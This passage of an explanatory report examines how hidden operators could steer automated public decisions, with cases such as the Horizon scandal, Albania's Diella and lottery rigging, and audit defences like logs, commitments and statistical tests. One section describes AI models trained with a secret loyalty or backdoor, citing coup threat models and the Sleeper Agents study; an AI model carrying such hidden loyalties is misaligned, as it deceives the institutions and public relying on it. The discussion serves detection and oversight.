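The High Court found otherwise in 2019, in Mr Justice Fraser's Horizon Issues judgment in *Bates v Post Office*, a civil case brought by 555 claimants. One of their witnesses, Richard Roll, who had worked in Fujitsu's support team from 2001 to 2004, said that he and his colleagues had changed branch data remotely, sometimes without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. Stephen Parker, a witness from Fujitsu, at first disputed this. After talking to colleagues, he conceded that support staff had been able to insert transactions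 through a branch's own counter. These transactions could look as if someone in the branch had entered them.

Fraser concluded that Fujitsu had been able to insert, edit or delete branch data without the sub-postmaster knowing. Fujitsu's records could not show everything its staff had done with this access, which a 2002 design document described as "unrestricted and unaudited". Logs of privileged users began only in 2009, and until July 2015 they recorded only when engineers logged on and off, not what they did in between.

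Evidence at the public inquiry showed that the Post Office had reason to doubt its denials. In 2014 the consultancy Deloitte told it that Fujitsu could post transactions to a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster accepting them. In January 2015 the chief executive, Paula Vennells, emailed colleagues while preparing to appear before a parliamentary committee. She asked whether remote access was possible and wrote that she hoped the answer was no.

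In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew in cases that depended on Horizon's figures. Neither judgment found that a remote change had caused a particular conviction or that engineers had altered accounts for their own benefit. Roll described people trying to fix faults, but an engineer who inserts a transaction that the record attributes to a sub-postmaster fits the definition of a hidden operator even if he means well.

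The denial also weakened the sub-postmasters' defence. A sub-postmaster who said she had not entered a particular transaction could hardly suggest who else might have, because the Post Office insisted that nobody else could.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. Shehu (2026) recalls in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that Rama promised public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". According to Lajmifundit.al's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale*, he also said that AI would handle 95% of procurement. People would no longer evaluate bids, but an official would sign at the end. Although that official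 would do little besides sign, Baum and Laux's definition would still count them as in the loop.

A week later the avatar addressed parliament from a screen. Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reports that the opposition members did not explain how they thought the government would use Diella to hide corruption. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, suggests that someone could do this by altering the software's code or tampering with its training data to favour certain bidders. If nobody could audit the system, this might leave no trace.

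Kayser-Bril also quotes a decree of 19 September under which Rama "assumes responsibility for the establishment and functioning" of Diella's virtual ministry. So although Diella has the title of minister, a human politician answers for the system. According to Transitions, Rama's office has since told the investigative outlet Slow Media Albania that Diella "does not make administrative or legal decisions autonomously", and that formal responsibility stays with the person or institution that uses it to make a final decision. If someone altered a result, Rama would be responsible under the decree and the official who relied on the result would be responsible under his office's statement, but neither text mentions the engineers.

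Diella's only demonstrated work is helping people use e-Albania and obtain documents, which is much more modest than awarding contracts. By the government's count, it had logged 972,000 interactions and issued 36,000 documents before its promotion. In February 2026 Shehu described it as still a chatbot, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her there was no public evidence that it had begun making decisions autonomously.

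The procurement system was still a plan in November 2026. That March, Rama had set 2027 as the completion date, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* reports that he later said local experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications, the World Bank had approved them, and construction was about to start. In November he described a narrower role for AI than he had announced the year before. It would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business so that firms would no longer have to gather papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

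Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and said that "contrary to what was said at the beginning" the process would not be closed off on Diella's screen. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that losing bidders could check every page by hand. This would help a company that finds the system misread its price, but would help less if someone had changed how the system rates risk, unless the pages also show how the system reached each rating and which version of the rules it used.

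At least three organisations have helped to produce or run Diella. The National Agency for Information Society, known as AKSHI, developed and oversees it. Diella's AI models run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and a private company helped to produce the avatar. Outsiders can't tell how much of the system each organisation could change, because AKSHI limits what it discloses, citing national security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

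### The charges against AKSHI's leaders

Three months after Rama presented Diella, a court placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, suspects both women of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). SPAK accuses two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri (also spelled Beqiraj), of leading the group.

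Prosecutors have investigated 19 tenders with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. According to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026), the group allegedly chose winners in advance, inflated contract values, and used threats and violence against competitors. Some of the agency's contracts were state secrets, which would have made outside scrutiny harder. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), citing an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that officials allegedly received cash hidden in wine boxes. Prosecutors also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders.

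No court has established any of this. IntelliNews reported in August 2026 that AKSHI's two leaders and two technology company owners faced charges, but that prosecutors had not indicted them and were still investigating. Delibashi left house arrest in March, according to Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI, Mirlinda Karcanaj del*. By November Karçanaj had to report regularly to the prosecutors, and Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case* still described the claims against her as accusations. A special court approved the seizure of assets worth over €40 million, though an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

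Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. French police had arrested Beqiri in July, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. On 23 October a court in Amiens refused to release him while it considered Albania's extradition request. He told the court that the case was purely political, according to Faktor.al's *Beqiri para gjykatës francezeve* (2026), and his lawyer dismissed the Albanian government's legal guarantees as drafts.

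There is no public evidence that anyone altered Diella's outputs. The charges described in these reports don't allege it, and IntelliNews notes that Diella's development was not among the tenders the scheme allegedly affected. Diella also wasn't choosing winners, so it made no procurement decisions that anyone could have altered. Rumours about Diella have gone further than the charges. Tirana Times describes a fabricated story about the "Albanian minister" that the Russian politician Vyacheslav Volodin presented as proof of the dangers of AI.

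The case gives Albanians a reason to ask who would control an AI that evaluates bids. If prosecutors prove the charges, the people who ran the agency with the most direct control over Diella were fixing public contracts while they ran it. That would show motive and opportunity, but showing that they used the software would still require evidence of a particular change to it. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, thinks the government deserves some credit for not interfering in the investigation, according to a *New York Times* article reprinted by Alfapress.

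The alleged methods also worked without any AI. Prosecutors say that officials favoured companies through unlawful criteria and that the group frightened rivals into dropping their appeals. If a tender requires experience that only one company has, a bid-scoring system that nobody has tampered with will still pick that company, and the record will show that the machine chose it. If threats have stopped the rival from appealing, nobody will use the right to check every page.

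### When people do the machine's work

A provider could also sell an automated system in which people secretly do the work. In April 2025, US prosecutors alleged a similar arrangement at Nate, a shopping app company, and charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate was a private company and made no government decisions. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that AI completed users' purchases, and he raised more than $40 million. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero, that workers in a call centre in the Philippines placed the orders by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to the real figures within the company.

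An indictment contains allegations, not findings. Even if all of them are true, the workers were presumably buying what customers had asked for, and the alleged victims were investors. The case is relevant here because people allegedly did all the work in place of the software. If a benefits system worked this way, whoever instructed the workers would decide the claims, and the software weights and cut-offs that an expert might inspect would have no effect on the decisions.

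Secretly having staff decide 10,000 claims a month would be hard, because somebody would have to pay them and they would have to stay quiet. A provider could do it much more easily for 20 claims that mattered to a friend, while software handled the rest. Response times might reveal the human decisions, because people usually take longer than software, which can answer in seconds at any hour.

Kayser-Bril describes a milder case inside a government. In March 2023, Romania's prime minister presented an AI adviser called Ion and held a live conversation with it, which later appeared to have been staged. Ion was supposed to summarise what citizens wanted, not to make decisions about them. But outsiders often see such a system only in a public demonstration, and this one was poor evidence of what the software could do by itself.

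### A model with a secret loyalty

An engineer who edits an income figure has to interfere again each time he wants a different result. A developer might avoid this by training a model to favour an undisclosed interest before any agency starts to use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) call this a secret loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought. Such a model appears to serve the institution that uses it but advances the interests of someone else, such as the head of the company that trained it. The developer would train it to favour that person in some situations and behave normally in others.

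The report is mainly about seizing a country, a much bigger aim than winning contracts. Someone who attempts a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or reveal the plan. Davidson and colleagues argue that future AI systems could replace many of these people. They also fear that if AI systems begin developing their own successors, a secretly loyal system could pass its loyalty on to them.

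The same idea would apply on a smaller scale to public tenders. Suppose a model scores bids out of 100 and secretly adds two points to each of one company's bids. Out of 100 tenders, the company would win 20 on fair scores and come second by less than two points in another 15. With the extra points, it wins 35. The model can supply a plausible reason for every score, and the official who approves the results sees only that some were close.

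There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could reliably train a hidden preference into a model. Many people work on training an advanced model, and some of them might notice. Training is also imprecise, so the preference could show up in the wrong place, as the secret instruction to Grok did. Davidson and colleagues reply that fewer people will need to be involved as AI takes over more of the research. Their argument therefore applies better to future developers than to a small contractor today.

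An insider who wants a few contracts has easier options than training a preference into the model. Changing a cut-off takes minutes, but an auditor can compare the new cut-off with the approved one. A trained preference is part of the model itself, so it would remain even if the agency published its instructions to the model and locked every engineer out of the database. A developer with a long-term interest might therefore find it worth the effort.

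Experimental evidence supports part of the argument, showing that a model can retain hidden, conditional behaviour despite attempts to correct it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the researchers planted it deliberately to study it, and recognising a year is far simpler than recognising a patron's interests across thousands of different tenders. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a risk and does not document a government model with a secret loyalty.

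An agency that buys a finished model usually can't see how the developer trained it. To rule out a secret loyalty, the agency would have to rely on the developer's word or on audits that search for hidden objectives.

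## Records that show who changed what

Most ways of steering an automated system require someone to act while it is in use, such as by moving a cut-off, editing an income figure or repeating a draw, and an agency can record each of these actions as it happens. The agency's records won't show a secret loyalty that a developer trained into the model before any agency installed it.

### What the log has to contain

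An audit log is a time-stamped record of inputs, outputs, system versions and human actions that an organisation keeps for later checking. The invented agency's file on the refused household contains only the date, the result and the official's name, and an auditor looking for a hidden operator would need much more.

| What the log records | What it could expose |
|---|---|
| Both income figures, as they arrived and as the system used them | An engineer who raises the tax office's figure and later restores it |
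| The version of the software, model and settings used for each claim | A cut-off of 40 when the approved one is 70 |
| Standing instructions to any language model | An added sentence that treats every income gap as fraud |
| The score, the recommendation and what the official saw | A result that somebody changed on its way to the screen |
| Approvals and overrides, with times and reasons | Claims that went through without anyone opening them |
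| Every run, including cancelled and repeated ones | Someone who reruns a case until the result suits them |
| Every use of privileged access, with a named person and a reason | The person who made a change, and their stated purpose |

Log entries on privileged access connect a change to a person. If three engineers share one maintenance password, the log can only show that one of them made the change. The reason given in each entry should be something a colleague can check, such as a fault report number. A reason that turns out to be false is also useful evidence.

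It is easy to forget to record what the official saw. An article on Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, distinguishes a promise of human review from the mechanism that makes it happen and the evidence that it happened in a particular case. An approval record may not show what information the official had or whether she evaluated it independently.

Records for systems made of several AI agents need more entries. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, propose an auditable chain from the source data to the action and its effects, with an entry each time one agent hands work to another. If one procurement agent summarises bids and another ranks them, an auditor could then check whether a price changed between the two steps.

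### Who should hold the log

A log is append-only if people can add entries but can't change or delete old ones. A common way to achieve this is to store a fingerprint of each entry in the next one. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program computes from the entry, and changing even one digit in the entry produces a different string. If an engineer alters entry 4,000, its fingerprint no longer matches the copy in entry 4,001.

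An engineer who controls the computer where the log is stored could change an entry and recompute every later one so that they match again. The agency can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint each day to an office he has no power over, such as the national audit office. The fingerprint reveals nothing about any claim, but if the engineer rewrites last week's log, it will no longer match the fingerprints the audit office holds. A state technology agency that runs systems for several ministries also shouldn't hold the only copy of their logs.

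An outside copy of the log doesn't help if the engineer can stop the system from making an entry. The program that grants him access should therefore record his name and reason before it lets him in, and then record what he does. For years, Fujitsu's logs showed only the times its engineers logged on and off Horizon.

Somebody also has to read the log. At five entries per claim, the invented agency would produce 50,000 entries a month, more than anyone is going to read. But the settings might change only a few times a month, and engineers might use their privileged access a few dozen times. Someone outside the technical team could compare each of those entries with the list of approved changes in an afternoon. If nobody has that job, a lowered cut-off can go unnoticed for years even though the log recorded it accurately.

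### Sealing the rules before the month begins

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes how an agency could prove "procedural regularity", which means that it made every decision under announced rules and applied them consistently. The paper argues that publishing the source code isn't enough, partly because some rules, such as those for choosing which tax returns to audit, lose their value if cheats can read them.

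Their main tool is the commitment, a published cryptographic fingerprint that fixes a rule or number in advance without revealing it. They compare it to a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the contents and the agency can't swap them later without being caught.

Suppose the invented agency uses a commitment for September. On 31 August it puts its complete rules, including the cut-off of 70, into a file. A program combines the file with a long random number, called the opening key, and computes the commitment. The agency publishes the commitment in the official gazette and keeps the file and key secret. The key protects rules that are easy to guess. Without it, someone who knew everything in the file except the cut-off could compute the commitment for each value from 0 to 100 and see which matched the published one.

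During September the system also makes a commitment to the inputs and result of each claim when it decides the claim. In October an auditor gets the rules file and the key, and checks that they produce the commitment in the gazette. If they do, the agency had exactly these rules on 31 August. She then picks 500 of September's 10,000 claims at random and replays them, running each one again with the recorded inputs and system version to see whether the result is the same.

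The household's claim comes out as "pay" because its score of 45 is below 70. But the agency refused it, and no official recorded an override. The rules, the inputs or the result must have changed.

To find out which, the auditor can first try other cut-offs. If all the mismatches disappear at 40, the live system was probably using 40. If an engineer raised the tax figure to 1,570 and restored it afterwards, the 1,470 now in the database won't match the commitment the system made when it decided the claim. If the rules and inputs were both correct and the log shows that the system recommended payment, somebody changed the result later.

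The replay doesn't show who did it. For that she needs the log of privileged access.

A sample of 500 claims is more than enough to detect a large change. If the lower cut-off affected 300 qualifying households, the sample would include about 15 of them, and the chance of it including none is less than one in a million. An operator who altered only ten claims would escape detection about 60% of the time. But a computer can replay a simple rule in a fraction of a second, so the auditor might as well replay all 10,000 claims.

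Agencies sometimes need to change their rules mid-month, and they can publish a new, dated commitment when they do. But they may use an urgent repair as an excuse to skip this step. Kroll and colleagues report that American election officials have often replaced certified voting software with updated, uncertified versions to get bug fixes or new functions.

An agency can also publish a commitment it cannot open, or destroy the key to one. The auditor then knows that the agency misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could punish the agency and assume the worst about the missing file, as courts may do when someone destroys evidence.

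Even a perfect match doesn't prove that a decision was right. If a clerk typed 1,740 instead of 1,470 before the system logged anything, the auditor will replay the wrong figure and get the same wrong refusal. To catch the error, she would have to ask the tax office for the original. The sealed rules might also contain a cut-off of 40 for one unpopular district, and the replay would only confirm that the agency had applied this biased rule as written. Someone still has to read the rules because, as Kroll and colleagues stress, procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy.

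### Proof without disclosure

In this example the household has to trust the auditor, because only she sees the rules. A zero-knowledge proof could let the household check for itself. This is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else.

A common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend wants to prove to him that the colours differ. He puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them to her and asks which he did. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

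Kroll and colleagues propose that an agency make separate commitments to its rules, the inputs in a case and the result. A proof then shows that these rules, applied to these inputs, produce this result, without revealing any of them. The agency could attach such a proof to every letter. If someone had secretly lowered the cut-off to 40, the agency couldn't produce a valid proof for the household's refusal, because under the rules it had committed to, the household would be paid. The agency could also prove some facts about the rules, for example that the result would have been the same if the applicant's gender were different. In a dispute, a court could still order the agency to open the commitments.

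*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same tools to American courts that issue secret surveillance orders. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies would publish cryptographic commitments to what they did, then prove in zero knowledge that their behaviour was consistent. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further by proposing records that nobody can back-date and that the public can audit even if both the data and the rules are secret. Both papers present researchers' designs for systems a government could build, but neither shows that a government has built one.

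However, secrecy makes the problem of biased rules worse. A valid proof would show a household that the agency had applied the same rules to it as to everyone else, but not whether those rules singled out its district. Unless the agency also proves that they did not, or lets an independent body read the rules, the proof could make an unfair system look more trustworthy than it is.

### Draws that neither side can choose

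An auditor can't replay an ordinary random draw, because the generator produces different numbers each time. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software compute all its random choices from a single recorded starting number, called a seed. Anyone with the seed can then repeat the draw exactly. But whoever chooses the seed also chooses the result, so no party should be able to choose it alone.

Suppose a court has ten judges, numbered 0 to 9. On Monday the court picks a secret number at random, say 7, and publishes a commitment to it. On Tuesday it fixes the list of cases and available judges. On Wednesday someone rolls a ten-sided die in public and gets a 5. The court then opens its commitment and adds 7 and 5 to get 12. The last digit is 2, so the case goes to judge 2.

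The court can't choose the judge, because it fixed the 7 before anyone knew the 5. Someone with a loaded die could force a 5, but wouldn't know which judge that would select. As long as one of the two numbers is random and nobody knows or controls both, nobody can choose the judge. A real system would use much longer numbers and mix in something unique to each case, so that the cases don't all go to judge 2.

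This also stops a registrar from getting the judge she wants by repeating the draw, because the same seed always gives the same judge. A party could recompute the draw independently, which nobody can do with the Polish courts' reports.

The court could still refuse to open its commitment when it dislikes the result, so the law would have to treat a refusal as misconduct rather than as a reason for a new draw. Kroll and colleagues also warn that an official who knows the coming random values can "shop" among them by reordering the cases, so the court has to fix the order first. Public randomness can also be poor. They mention that the 1969 US lottery to draft soldiers by birthday turned out to be biased, although it used a physical draw.

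Their main example is the US diversity visa lottery, which awards 50,000 visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. Its software took random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat a draw. In the 2012 fiscal year lottery, programming errors and lax management made the initial results incorrect. Some applicants suspected that the government favoured certain people, and this suspicion could expose winners to reprisals for supposedly collaborating with the United States.

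Publishing the list of entrants would help outsiders check the draw, but many applicants don't want anyone to know they applied. Kroll and colleagues therefore propose that the State Department commit to its software and to all the applications, draw part of the seed in public, and give a zero-knowledge proof of the result. They admit that it is hard to prove that nobody added "shills", fake entries whose winning places an insider could give to anyone.

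### A lottery machine that had passed its audit

The Iowa-based Multi-State Lottery Association provided random number generators that 37 US states and territories used, according to Fortune's *Lottery probe expands* (2015). Its director of security, Eddie Tipton, rigged draws. A security firm had audited a machine that Wisconsin used, but according to court documents reported by the ABA Journal, someone installed additional code afterwards.

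Investigators first became suspicious because of a ticket that won a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot in December 2010. A year later, a few hours before the deadline to claim the prize, lawyers for a trust in Belize presented the ticket but refused to reveal who had bought it. The Iowa Lottery didn't pay and requested a criminal investigation, which produced no results at first. GGB News' *Supreme court overturns rigging conviction* describes how investigators released petrol station video in 2014 that showed a man in a hooded jacket, who turned out to be Tipton, buying the ticket.

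A jury convicted Tipton in 2015, and investigators asked other states to review their past jackpots. They recovered the Wisconsin machine, in effect replayed earlier draws on it, and got "the very same 'winning numbers'" from a program that was supposed to be random. The ABA Journal reports that authorities linked Tipton to six big payouts, all from draws on 23 November or 29 December between 2005 and 2011.

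In June 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court held that the tampering charge against Tipton should have failed because it came too late and the state had not shown due diligence, as Justia's *State v. Tipton* (2017) summarises. The ruling had little practical effect because Tipton had already agreed to plead guilty to a broader charge, according to Fox Business' *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long*. That August he was sentenced to up to 25 years, according to The Gazette (2017), after a seven-year investigation involving five states.

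An audit certificate covers only the software the auditor inspected, as it was that day. If the association had recorded a fingerprint of each machine's software before every draw, someone could have compared it with the audited version and noticed the extra code. Someone other than the director of security would have had to make that comparison. A seed that depended on dice rolled in public after ticket sales closed would have been even better, because nobody could have known the winning numbers in time to buy a ticket.

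### Language models that don't repeat themselves

Investigators could recreate the Wisconsin draws because the altered program produced the same numbers when they ran it again. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently each time. To reduce this variation, an agency can record the random seed or set the model to always choose the most probable word. Even then, tiny rounding differences may change which word the model picks when the choice between two is close, and so change everything after it. These differences can depend on what else the computers are processing.

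If a replay gives "pay" and the log shows "refuse", the auditor can't conclude that somebody interfered, because the model can give different answers to the same claim. She could run the claim 100 times. If the model recommends payment 60 times, the refusal is very weak evidence of interference. If it recommends payment 99 times, the refusal is unlikely, but a system that handles 10,000 claims will produce many unlikely results by chance. She would have more reason for suspicion if most of the unlikely refusals came from one district.

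It can also be hard to tell which model wrote an answer. An agency that uses a model over the internet receives only text, and the provider might have replaced the approved model with a cheaper or altered one. An auditor who has a copy of the approved model can give it the recorded prompt and answer, and calculate the probability it assigns to each word. Text from a different model, or from the same model with a secret extra instruction, will tend to contain more words to which the approved model assigns a low probability. A very similar model could still pass this check.

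The provider could instead store a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. The auditor would then run the model herself and accept the fingerprint if it is close enough to the one from her own run. Some computer chips can also sign a statement about the software they have loaded, but the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer as well as the provider.

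None of this would reveal a secret loyalty, because every replay of the approved model would reproduce that loyalty. A proof about the training would be more useful, since it could tie the finished model to the data the developer claims to have used. A research summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that producing such proofs with a leading zero-knowledge method takes a prohibitive amount of computation for machine-learning training, and presents a less demanding combination of methods. Checking a score against 70 takes very little computation by comparison, so simple eligibility systems are a much more realistic place to start.

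### Dutch agencies that didn't know who had access

An agency has to know who has privileged access before it can log who uses that access. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that six of the nine organisations it examined did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The Court had developed a list of basic requirements in 2021, covering governance, data, privacy, IT management and ethics. Three of the nine algorithms met all of them, including one that helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive. One of the other six decides on housing benefit much as the invented agency could. It pays automatically if an application meets every condition, and otherwise an official reviews the application.

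The full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), found that four of the nine algorithms made some decisions automatically. Three of those four, which handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic business support, belonged to organisations with inadequate IT controls. The Court of Audit chose algorithms it considered risky, so it warns against generalising to the whole government. It also described a risk of unauthorised access but no case of anyone using such access to steer decisions.

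The migration directorate and the national identity office had both outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, which made matters worse. The identity office couldn't independently check whether its software judged passport photographs correctly, so it might have had no way to tell if an outside engineer had altered the software.

The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. In its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Court called the response of the police and the migration service particularly worrying because it seemed to conflict with her intentions. A motion in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, later cited the poor access management at the six organisations.

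The Court was examining three algorithms in 2025, as in previous years, according to a letter to parliament that February, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Its audit of 2025 was to include algorithms at Customs and the police, according to a letter from the Algemene Rekenkamer. At three a year, the Court will reach only a small share of the systems in use. DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the Court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. The government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of them, and only 5% were in the public register of algorithms.

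The EU's AI Act will require logging for high-risk systems once its rules for them apply. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short to reveal a gradual change. The lawyers in the Velesaca case needed more than six years of data to show how far releases had fallen.

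Article 12 doesn't require logs to be append-only or held by an outside party. It specifies what logs must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, and those logs must name the people who verified a match. An agency running a benefits system could probably comply without recording which engineer opened the settings or why.

The Dutch government rated 30 of its AI systems as high-risk. The Algemene Rekenkamer found that organisations have an incentive to avoid that rating, because a system without it doesn't have to meet the Act's strict requirements, including the requirement to keep logs.

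## Statistical tests and model audits that look for hidden influence

A journalist or a losing party usually can't get an agency's logs but may be able to get its results, because judgments name the judges and tender notices name the winners. Steering decisions can leave a pattern in these results even if the person responsible left no trace in a log. But a pattern alone rarely shows who caused it, and an innocent cause can produce the same pattern.

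### One judge with 38 cases

Suppose a court promises each of its ten judges an equal chance at every case, and one judge has received 38 of the 200 politically sensitive cases it has heard. With equal chances, each judge would get 20 on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far chance typically moves a count from its average, is the square root of 200 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 4.2. The judge has 18 more cases than average, or about 4.2 standard deviations. If the court repeatedly assigned 200 cases by an honest draw, a given judge would get 38 or more about once in every 12,000 repetitions.

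However, nobody picked this judge before looking at the figures. Any of the ten judges would have attracted attention with 38 cases, so the chance that a fair draw gives one of them that many is about ten times higher, or 1 in 1,200. That is still strong evidence that the draw didn't work as promised. It would be much weaker if a researcher had found the result by searching through 50 types of case, with 200 cases in each. She would have made 500 comparisons, and even if every draw were fair, she would find a result like this about 4% of the time. She can avoid the problem by writing down which cases count as sensitive before she sees who got them.

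A registrar who steers only five of the 200 cases is much harder to catch. The preferred judge gets those five and, on average, 19.5 of the other 195. Her expected total of 24.5 is about one standard deviation above the 20 expected from random assignment. Suppose the court investigates any judge with 33 or more sensitive cases, a total that at least one of the ten would reach by luck about 3% of the time. With five cases steered to her, the preferred judge would also reach it only about 3% of the time. The registrar would have to steer about 14 cases before the test had an even chance of catching it.

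A shorter list can help. If the researcher had listed in advance the 20 cases the minister cared about most, and all five steered cases were among them, the preferred judge would average 6.5 of the 20 instead of two, a difference of more than three standard deviations.

These calculations assume that the court promised equal chances. If only three judges speak the language of a case, each should get a third of such cases. If the software evens out workloads instead of drawing lots, the totals should vary much less than in a lottery, and even 26 cases might need an explanation.

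### A rise in refusals

The invented benefits agency never promised to refuse people at random, so an auditor needs something else to compare its results with. She could use the agency's earlier results, as Velesaca's lawyers did with ICE's release figures. Suppose the system normally refuses 100 of the 1,000 claims one district handles each month, but refuses 130 a month after someone secretly lowers the cut-off. A difference of 30 between two months is only about two standard deviations, so chance alone could produce it fairly often. If the auditor compares the six months before the change with the six months after, the difference grows to about five standard deviations.

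She still has to rule out other causes, such as a recession or a new law. She can compare neighbouring districts, where most of these causes would also have raised refusals. The mismatch scores would be even more informative. If refusals used to jump at a score of 70 and now jump at 40, somebody or something has almost certainly changed the cut-off. But if a hidden operator has interfered since the system's first day, she has no period without interference to use for comparison.

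An auditor can also check which officials override which refusals. If the agency assigns claims to its five officials at random, they should each see a similar mix. Suppose four of them each override about ten refusals a month and the fifth overrides 30. She may be the most careful, which seems likely if her extra overrides are spread across all kinds of households. But if 20 of her overrides were for clients of the same consultant, the agency should investigate.

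### What a 5% check can find

Suppose officials check a random 5% of the invented agency's 10,000 monthly claims, or 500 claims, and a hidden operator steers 50 claims a month. Each steered claim has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 50 are left out is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8%. The sample therefore includes at least one steered claim in about 92% of months.

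That figure is misleading, because a reviewer who opens a steered claim may not notice anything wrong. If reviewers recognise one in ten of the steered claims they open, each steered claim has a 0.5% chance of being sampled and recognised, and the chance of detecting at least one of the 50 falls to about 22%.

Doubling the sample would raise this to about 39%, as would teaching reviewers to recognise two steered claims in ten instead of one. But the larger sample might help less than this, because officials would have 45 minutes for each claim instead of 90 and might recognise fewer steered ones. Continuing the original check over a longer period works better. If the operator steers 50 claims every month for a year, the check has about a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even then, the reviewer may put it down to an ordinary mistake.

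The agency could also aim its checks at the claims it worries about most. If all 50 steered claims are among its 1,000 refusals, and officials use all 500 checks on refusals, the chance of detection in one month goes back up to 92%. But that would leave no checks for approved claims, which is where any payments to the operator's friends would be.

### Manual assignments at a Swiss court

Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court has about 70 judges and hears appeals against federal authorities. It has used software to form its panels since 2007. Büchel, Kiener and colleagues (2023), in *Automated assignment of judges to court panels*, linked the software's logs to 47,291 published judgments on cases from 2008 to 2018. In 45% of those judgments, somebody had chosen at least one judge by hand.

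The software chooses judges by fit and workload rather than by lot, although some of the court's internal rules describe it as random. Staff enter each judge's languages and intended workload, then the language of the case and sometimes its field of law. The software finds the judges who fit and picks the panel with the lowest combined workload so far. Chance matters only when two panels tie, which is extremely rare. A user can also pick a judge from a menu and type a reason into a comment box, or bypass the software and change the panel in the court's case management system.

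Büchel, Kiener and colleagues, in *Automatisierte Spruchkörperbildung an Gerichten*, the longer German version of the study, divide the judgments as follows.

| How the court formed the panel | Share of judgments |
|---|---|
| Automatically, in a single run | 53% |
| Automatically, after more than one run | 2% |
| At least one judge chosen by hand in the software | 28% |
| At least one judge changed outside the software | 17% |

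The software did not record the changes in the last row. The researchers found them by comparing the last panel in the software's log with the judges named on the front page of the judgment. This method is useful for other investigations too, because neither record alone would have shown the change.

Büchel and colleagues found no recorded reason in 40% of the cases with a manual assignment. Most of these were changes made outside the software. In the rest, the user had left the comment box practically empty, which was possible because the software accepted a single full stop as a reason. The most common recorded reason by far was a rule in the asylum divisions that judges should be native speakers of the language of the case, followed by related cases and absent judges.

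For these reasons, 45% isn't a count of manipulated panels. The software couldn't apply the native-speaker rule, so staff had to. The court told the researchers that most changes outside the software probably redistributed work or brought in deputies. Büchel and colleagues warn against hastily calling such interventions manipulative, because no court can automate every assignment. They measured how often people intervened and the reasons given, but not whether the new judges decided differently from those they replaced. That comparison would be a better test for steering, and the logs name both sets of judges.

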